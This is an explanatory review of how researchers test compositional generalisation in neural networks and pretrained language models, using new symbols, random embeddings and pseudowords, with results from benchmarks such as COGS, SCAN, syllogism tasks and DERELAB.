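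The researchers say only that collapse may explain the delay. Adjectives and letters also have an advantage unrelated to collapse, because they appear in many of the model's training texts, where letters are often used as variable names. Giving the unused tokens new random vectors before the extra training would distinguish between the two explanations. If learning became much faster, the similarity of the old vectors would be the cause of the delay.

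### How a test should produce its new vectors

A network may fail on new symbols because it has not learned the structure. It may also fail because the symbols' vectors are almost identical or unlike any it has processed, or because it can use a symbol in its input but cannot output it. Anyone reporting such a test therefore has to state where the new vectors came from. "Symbols absent from training" could refer to unused rows of a trained embedding table or to newly drawn random vectors, and the same network may do well on one and badly on the other.

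The coffee-shop experiments are fairly safe in this respect because the new vectors came from the same distribution as the old ones and couldn't collapse during training.

For a transformer with trained embeddings, a few measurements would narrow down the cause of a failure. The experimenter can report the cosine similarities among the new vectors and compare problems that contain one new symbol with problems that contain several. If the network fails only on problems with several, it probably can't tell the symbols apart. Asking the network to repeat a new symbol tests separately whether it can output one, and a yes/no question with no written reasoning removes the need to output the symbol.

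Another option is to design the vectors from the start so that new symbols can be added later. *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol, 2024) gives each variable a vector in two parts. The first part is learned, shared by all variables, and marks them as variables. The second part is random, distinguishes one variable from another, and changes at every training step. A variable added after training gets the shared part and a new random part, so its vector has the same form as those used in training. Networks trained this way handled more variables than they were trained on, in copying and in logic problems.

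Işık and colleagues also propose a score for consistency under renaming. The experimenter renames the variables in a problem in several ways, collects the answers, and reverses the renaming in each. If n versions produce u different answers, the score is

1 − (u − 1)/(n − 1).

A network that gives three different answers across ten versions scores 1 − 2/9 = 0.78. The score measures how well the network meets the renaming condition, not whether its answers are correct, so a network that always gives the same wrong answer scores 1.

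Random vectors alone don't guarantee a perfect score, because a different draw can change the answer. In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) remove the randomness. Their transformer processes one version of the text for each variable. For "if A then B", one version reads "if this then other" and the second reads "if other then this". Renaming A and B as C and D produces the same two versions, so only the names in the answer can change. Işık and Li prove this for any renaming.

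Such a network treats renamed problems consistently because of its design, just as a network with rotary encodings treats shifted positions consistently, so this consistency is not evidence of learning. Renamed problems can still show whether a standard transformer has memorised names. For the design by Işık and Li, the only informative measure is the share of correct answers on problems whose structure differs from that of the training problems.

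## New words for models that have already read the language

A benchmark can keep a word out of certain contexts in its training set and then test the word in those contexts. The combinations are new to a network that started from random weights, because the training set is the only language it has processed. But a pretrained language model has already processed a large part of the web, which almost certainly includes the word in the withheld contexts.

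Psychologists use made-up words to test whether children have learned a rule or only remember examples. In 1958, Jean Berko showed children a creature called a wug and asked them to name two of them. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, point out that the same test with a slug would prove little, because the child might simply remember the word "slugs". They argue that tests of pretrained models had the same flaw, because they used words the models could already have seen in pretraining.

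### A benchmark with withheld words

Their example is COGS, a benchmark in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, include the training sentence "A hedgehog ate the cake", whose logical form is

*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

Each x stands for a thing or an event, and its number is the position of the matching word, counting from zero. The hedgehog is x₁, the eating is x₂ and the cake is x₄. The agent does the eating, the theme is the food, and the asterisk marks a noun that follows "the".

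In the COGS training set, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject. The test set contains sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object. COGS has 24,155 training examples and covers 21 differences of this kind between training and test, with 1,000 test sentences for each. Where the difference depends on a particular word, that word appears in only one training example, because people can often use a new word correctly after hearing it once or a few times.

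In 18 of the 21 cases, a word appears in a kind of sentence that is familiar from training, but the model has never seen that word in it. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) compares these lexical cases to filling fixed templates, and the comparison also fits the coffee-shop test with new fillers. The other three cases are structural. Two nest phrases more deeply than any training sentence. The third attaches a phrase such as "on the table" to the subject, although in training such phrases only follow objects.

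An answer counts only if the whole formula is right, so random guessing would score practically zero. A more useful baseline is 18/21, or 85.7%, the score of a network that solves every lexical case and no structural one.

Kim and Linzen trained LSTMs and transformers on COGS from scratch. The networks got 96 to 99% of ordinary test sentences right, but only 16 to 35% of the sentences that tested gaps in the training data. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) reported about 83% on those sentences with T5, a language model that Google had pretrained on web text. When Kim and colleagues repeated this experiment, nearly all of T5's success was on the lexical cases, where earlier exposure to the word could have helped. It scored 96.3% on those and 5.3% on the structural cases.

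Exposure is probably not the only benefit of pretraining. Orhan also found that models pretrained only on other languages, or only on program code, did better on COGS than models trained from scratch, even though their pretraining data probably contained few English sentences with words such as "hedgehog".

### New strings and new vectors

Kim and colleagues replaced the 21 withheld words with new ones, in both the sentences and the formulas. In the first experiment, each word became a string of letters, such as "bahufowu", and a search of T5's pretraining text confirmed that the strings did not occur there. T5 splits an unknown word into shorter pieces, and it already has a trained vector for each piece. In the second experiment, each word became a new entry in T5's vocabulary, with a single new vector.

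The researchers then trained T5 further on COGS until it gave the correct formula for every sentence that introduced a new word. They also wrote a test set in which the new words appear in different sentences but in the same roles as in training. For example, if "bahufowu" was a subject in training, it is also a subject in this test set. The table gives the percentage of correct formulas, averaged over five runs.

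| Form of the withheld words | All 21 cases | 18 lexical cases | New words in familiar roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 83.3 | 96.3 | 97.3 |
| New strings (range over four kinds) | 64.2–69.2 | 74.0–79.8 | 69.9–78.3 |
| New vectors, random | 32.3 | 36.8 | 79.3 |
| New vectors, close to the average of T5's existing ones | 6.0 | 7.0 | 37.9 |
| Vectors in T5's table that pretraining never used | 5.9 | 6.8 | 40.4 |

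Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overestimated how well T5 generalises. The overestimate is 14 to 19 percentage points based on the strings, and about 51 points based on the best of the new vectors.

In the last column, T5 did no better with "bahufowu" in a familiar role than in a new one, so its losses on strings seem to come from the strange words themselves and not from the new roles. The comparison is approximate, because the extra test set has 12,000 sentences and the lexical cases have 18,000, so the two can't match sentence for sentence. Still, the drop is only weak evidence that T5 failed to learn how subjects and objects work.

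The random vectors gave different results. In familiar roles, T5 handled them about as well as the strings (79.3%), but in new roles its accuracy fell to 36.8%. Unfamiliar input can't explain that drop, because both test sets contain the same unfamiliar words. Kim and colleagues also checked whether T5 was unable to output the new words. About 97% of its formulas for the lexical cases contained at least one new word, but most of those formulas were wrong.

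### Why a new vector did worse than a new string

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments to how the words are embedded, but they don't identify a mechanism. The new vector may come to encode the word's grammatical role. Further training adjusts this vector along with the rest of the network, using only one sentence that contains the word. If the word is a subject there, a vector that means "subject" fits the sentence as well as one that only identifies the word. T5 has already used the vectors for the pieces of "bahufowu" in many different positions, so a single sentence should change their meaning less. Keeping the new vectors fixed during the extra training would test this explanation.

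The starting values also mattered. The averaged vectors differed from one another only by a little added noise, and training tends to make the vectors of unused words nearly identical, as Lazić and colleagues found in later models. T5 may therefore have had trouble telling the new words apart, which would explain why these two versions did badly even in familiar roles.

Pretraining itself lowered accuracy in the experiment with new vectors. A small version of T5 scored 74.9% on all 21 cases with no pretraining, but only 27.9% after full pretraining. The researchers also pretrained this version on smaller amounts of text to test whether more text steadily lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell to 51.6% after 50 million tokens, rose to 78.7% after 100 million, and was 72.2% after a billion. The overall correlation between accuracy and the amount of text was weak (−0.29, p = 0.07). The fully pretrained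 model had also learned from web pages instead of Wikipedia, so the amount of text alone can't explain its low score.

### The replication with other models and tasks

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, repeated the experiment with strings on more models and benchmarks. One benchmark was SCAN, where a network translates commands such as "turn left after jump twice" into lists of actions. They used a version that withholds "turn left" from longer commands in training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each network. T5 and BART are pretrained, and the other networks learned only from the benchmark.

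| Network | COGS, real words | COGS, pronounceable strings | COGS, random letters | SCAN, real words | SCAN, pronounceable strings | SCAN, random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 82.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 70.3 | 20.0 | 17.7 |
| BART | 78.6 | 44.5 | 33.5 | 63.1 | 37.7 | 23.9 |
| Transformer | 56.1 | 57.6 | 56.6 | 64.8 | 60.4 | 61.9 |
| LSTM (one direction) | 21.3 | 22.6 | 22.3 | 61.1 | 69.4 | 59.0 |

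The two networks trained from scratch serve as a control. They had seen neither "hedgehog" nor "bahufowu" before training, so for them the change only renames a word. Their scores hardly changed on COGS, so the new strings did not make the task itself harder. Their scores changed a little more on SCAN, but they also varied by 10 to 18 points between runs of the same network.

T5 outperformed the ordinary transformer on both benchmarks with real words, but the ordinary transformer did better with the strings.

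The pattern has exceptions. Neural-BTG, a network designed for this kind of generalisation and not pretrained, also lost accuracy. On GeoQuery, a set of human-written questions about US geography, its accuracy fell from 79.0% to 69.0% with pronounceable strings, while T5's fell only from 92.5% to 89.4%. The size of the drop therefore depends on the task as well as on pretraining.

T5's score on COGS also fell further in Sun and colleagues' test than in Kim and colleagues'. Kim and colleagues trained T5 for five times as many steps on the new strings as on the real words, which may explain some of the difference. Scoring details can matter even more. If Sun and colleagues had required the spaces in T5's formulas to match exactly, T5 would have scored 0% on COGS even with real words.

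### Whether the structural cases are fair

New words don't help with the three structural cases. To be sure that a pretrained model had never processed a sentence with three nested phrases, researchers would have to remove every such sentence from its pretraining text. Even for a network trained from scratch, it isn't clear what a failure on these cases means.

In 2019, before COGS existed, Geiger and other researchers argued that a test of generalisation is unfair if the training data do not sufficiently support the required rule. COGS supports the lexical cases well, since thousands of training sentences show that nouns can be both subjects and objects. But every phrase like "on the table" in training follows an object. *ReCOGS* (2023) points out that this might suggest such phrases belong only with objects.

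*ReCOGS* also found two less interesting reasons for the low scores. The formulas contain redundant symbols, and networks must predict the exact number of every variable, which is a word's position in the sentence. In "The cake burned", the burning is x₂, but in "The cake on the table burned" it is x₅. A network can correctly identify who did what and still be marked wrong because a phrase in the middle shifted the later words, much as a padding word does. The paper's modified version of the benchmark, also called ReCOGS, takes account of both problems.

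According to *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026), Jabbar and colleagues argued in 2025, more strongly than before, that a fair test must meet this condition. The 2026 paper agrees that all three structural cases fail it, but still considers them reasonable tests because it aims for human-like generalisation, and people can understand a familiar phrase in a new role.

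The two positions answer different questions. A network that fails on an unfair case has learned a different rule from the one people would choose, but both rules fit the training data, so the network has not necessarily missed anything in it. The failure matters to anyone who wants human-like generalisation, but it is a weaker criticism than saying that the network memorised its training data.

### Random vectors for nonsense nouns and verbs

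Two years before the T5 experiments, *Probing Linguistic Systematicity* (Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell, 2020) tested networks on new words with random vectors to see whether words such as "all", "some" and "not" keep their meaning with unfamiliar nouns and verbs. People can tell that "All blickets wug" contradicts "Some blickets don't wug" without knowing what a blicket is.

Goodwin and colleagues trained four types of network to read pairs of sentences in a small artificial language and choose which of seven logical relations held between them. Uniform guessing would score 14%. The nouns and verbs came in blocks, with six of each per block. The networks trained on either 20 or 185 blocks and were then tested on 20 blocks of new words. None of the networks was pretrained, so they had not seen the test words before.

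The training words and the new words all started with random vectors from the same distribution, but training changed only the training words' vectors. Goodwin and colleagues therefore checked whether the two sets of vectors were still similar after training. The sets overlapped in a two-dimensional plot, and the vectors' lengths did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.85).

The researchers also report an average cosine similarity of 0.999 between trained and new words, with a standard deviation of 0.058. These numbers can't both be right, because cosine similarity has a maximum of 1, and values that average 0.999 can't vary that much. The 0.999 is probably the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, because unrelated random vectors of 300 numbers would have an average distance of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.058.

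On this reading, the check shows that the new words were unrelated to the old ones, but not that the two groups were alike. For example, the trained vectors could have formed clusters of related words and still had an average distance of about 1 from a random vector. The similarities within each group would have been more informative.

All four networks scored between 93% and 96% on new combinations of known words. The table shows how often they recognised a contradiction between two sentences that shared a new noun and a new verb, as in the blicket example.

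| Network | Trained on 20 blocks | Trained on 185 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with gates (GRU) | 55.7% | 84.2% |
| Convolutional network | 73.3% | 73.7% |
| LSTM with attention | 23.7% | 80.0% |
| LSTM that keeps the largest values (InferSent) | 90.7% | 85.5% |

Training on more varied words greatly helped two of the networks, as it did in the coffee-shop experiments, but not the other two. Most of the other relations were easier.

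The scores also varied between blocks of new words, with standard deviations of 11 to 20 points. The blocks had the same structure but different random vectors for their words, so the networks' answers must have depended on those vectors. This dependence directly violates the renaming condition, and the average score alone would not have revealed it.

In another test, Goodwin and colleagues took sentence pairs that a network had classified correctly and reversed the order of the sentences. A contradiction remains a contradiction in either order. After training on 20 blocks, the networks classified the reversed contradictions correctly only 57 to 67% of the time. They had classified the same pairs, with the same new words, correctly in the original order, so unfamiliar vectors are a poor explanation for these errors.

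### Pseudowords in logic problems

Researchers outside an AI company usually can't add a vector to its models, but they can put a pseudoword in the text. Recent tests of language models therefore mostly use pseudowords.

Bertolazzi, Vargas Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning*, used pseudowords in syllogisms. With real words, one such argument is that all cats are animals, all tulips are plants and no animals are plants, so no cats are tulips. A model receives at least 26 premises and a conclusion, and has to pick out the smallest set of premises that proves the conclusion. Pseudowords replace all the nouns, so knowing about cats and tulips doesn't help.

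Guessing doesn't help either. A list of 26 premises has about 67 million subsets, and only one is correct. Even a guesser who knew the answer had two premises would be right only 0.3% of the time (1 in 325).

The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, a family of open language models, on problems with pseudowords, each made from two common English syllables. They then tested the models on new problems with three kinds of names: pseudowords used in training, pseudowords not used in training, and constants made of an X and a number, such as X2435. They trained some of the models with meta-learning, which here means that every prompt included three solved problems of the same logical type.

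| Model and training | Pseudowords from training | New pseudowords | X and a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, ordinary | 85.6% | 83.3% | 38.5% |
| 1.5 billion weights, meta-learning | 93.1% | 93.2% | 74.2% |
| 3 billion weights, ordinary | 93.0% | 91.5% | 53.1% |
| 3 billion weights, meta-learning | 96.2% | 96.1% | 83.2% |
| 7 billion weights, ordinary | 95.8% | 94.9% | 57.8% |
| 7 billion weights, meta-learning | 98.1% | 98.0% | 86.9% |

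Bertolazzi and colleagues found that new pseudowords made almost no difference, so the models had not just memorised the names in their training problems. But the largest model with ordinary training lost 37 points with the constants, although the logic was the same. A test with only new pseudowords would have missed this sensitivity to names.

Meta-learning reduced the loss to 11 points for models of that size, perhaps because it taught them to rely more on the form of an argument. The solved examples in the prompt may also have helped more directly, by showing the models what an answer with names like X2435 looks like.

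The researchers also tested two older OpenAI models without further training. GPT-4o found the right premises in 15.9% of problems, or 39.8% when the prompt contained solved examples. o3-mini, which works through a problem before answering, scored 68.0% and 88.5%. The gain from examples suggests that part of the difficulty was understanding the task. Both models were given only pseudowords, so the scores don't show how much harder these were than real nouns.

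### Pseudowords when a conclusion has to change

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses pseudowords to test defeasible reasoning, in which new facts can overturn an earlier conclusion. For example, if birds normally fly and Pip is a bird, it is reasonable to conclude that Pip flies, until we learn that Pip is a penguin. A language model could answer this from what it learned about penguins in training. Sadhu and colleagues use names such as Kitylu, Atool and Deraw so that a correct answer has to come from the facts in the conversation.

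After each new fact, the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to whether the conclusion holds. Uniform guessing would score 33%. The test has 18,390 questions in 900 conversations, and the nine models include GPT-5.1 and several versions of Google's Gemma 4. On the harder problems about general rules and their exceptions, Gemma 4 12B got 79.1% of these answers right, GPT-5.1 got 55.1%, and Llama 3.1 70B got 31.4%, which is slightly below zero after correcting for chance.

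Sadhu and colleagues then looked at cases where a model had just answered "yes". On problems about rules and exceptions, GPT-5.1 was right about 97% of the time when the next fact supported the conclusion, but only 3.5% of the time when it defeated the conclusion. A rule that always repeated the previous "yes" would score almost the same. GPT-5.1's error was systematic, like that of the coffee-shop networks that always answered with a training filler.

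The strange names are unlikely to have caused such errors. The models also had to say whether each new fact strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini recognised 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but changed its answer to the main question in only 20.3% of those cases. It had evidently connected the pseudowords well enough to judge the effect of the facts.

The other comparison involves Qwen3-32B, which can answer directly or after writing out its reasoning. It was 67 points more accurate on supporting facts than on defeating ones when it answered directly, but the difference almost disappeared when it reasoned first. The weights and pseudowords were the same in both cases, so the pseudowords did not prevent the model from solving the problems.

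The main test uses pseudowords throughout, so it can show that models fail when they can't rely on real-world knowledge, but not how much better they would do with real words such as "penguin".

### What a pseudoword leaves in place

Although a pseudoword is new, a language model splits it into pieces whose vectors were trained on real text, and these can carry hints. An ending such as "-s" or "-ed", for example, may indicate a noun or a verb. Some pseudowords also resemble particular real words. Bertolazzi and colleagues made their second set of pseudowords from 500 English nouns, with ten variants of each, and note that their own syllable method occasionally produced a real English word.

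Models don't always do better when the new words resemble English. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, T5 did slightly worse with short pronounceable strings like "bahufowu" (64.2%) than with the other three kinds of string, including random letters (68.1 to 69.2%). In the replication, pronounceable strings made little difference to T5, but BART scored 11 points higher with them than with random letters. Experimenters can't assume that a model gets negligible hints from spelling until they have tried more than one kind of string.

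A random embedding removes these hints, but it creates problems of its own in a pretrained model.

| | Pseudoword | New random embedding |
|---|---|---|
| What the experimenter changes | Only the text | The model's vocabulary and vectors |
| Information in the new word | Familiar pieces, endings, possible resemblance to real words | None at first, but further training can add some |
| How the model outputs the word | Several familiar pieces in the right order | One new item |
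| Main alternative explanation for success | Hints from the spelling | Learned familiarity, if training reuses the vector |
| Main alternative explanation for failure | Strings that are hard to copy or to tell apart | Vectors unlike those the later layers learned to process |

Kim and colleagues recommend choosing between the two methods based on the question being asked. Pseudowords are enough to test how a model handles the new words it will meet in ordinary use. They are also closer to experiments with people, who hear nonsense words made of familiar sounds. Testing whether a network works like a symbolic system, in which names make no difference, is more demanding. For that, Kim and colleagues suggest using both methods, and possibly others, to see whether the results stay the same.

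If the results change, the experimenter still has to find out why. A model might do badly on the constants in the syllogism test because its reasoning depends on names that look like nouns. But it might also mix up the constants, which all begin with X and use the same ten digits, so X2435 and X2453 are easier to confuse than "wug" and "blump". Or it might copy a constant incorrectly, and a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong.

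A few controls could distinguish between these explanations. Asking the model to repeat a premise would test copying on its own, as with new symbols in a transformer. Using pseudowords that differ by a single letter would show whether similar names are enough to cause the drop, and using constants such as Q7 and K2 would show whether the drop persists when names are short and distinct. If a model repeats the premises perfectly but still fails to find the proof with short, distinct constants, strange input is no longer a good explanation for the failure.
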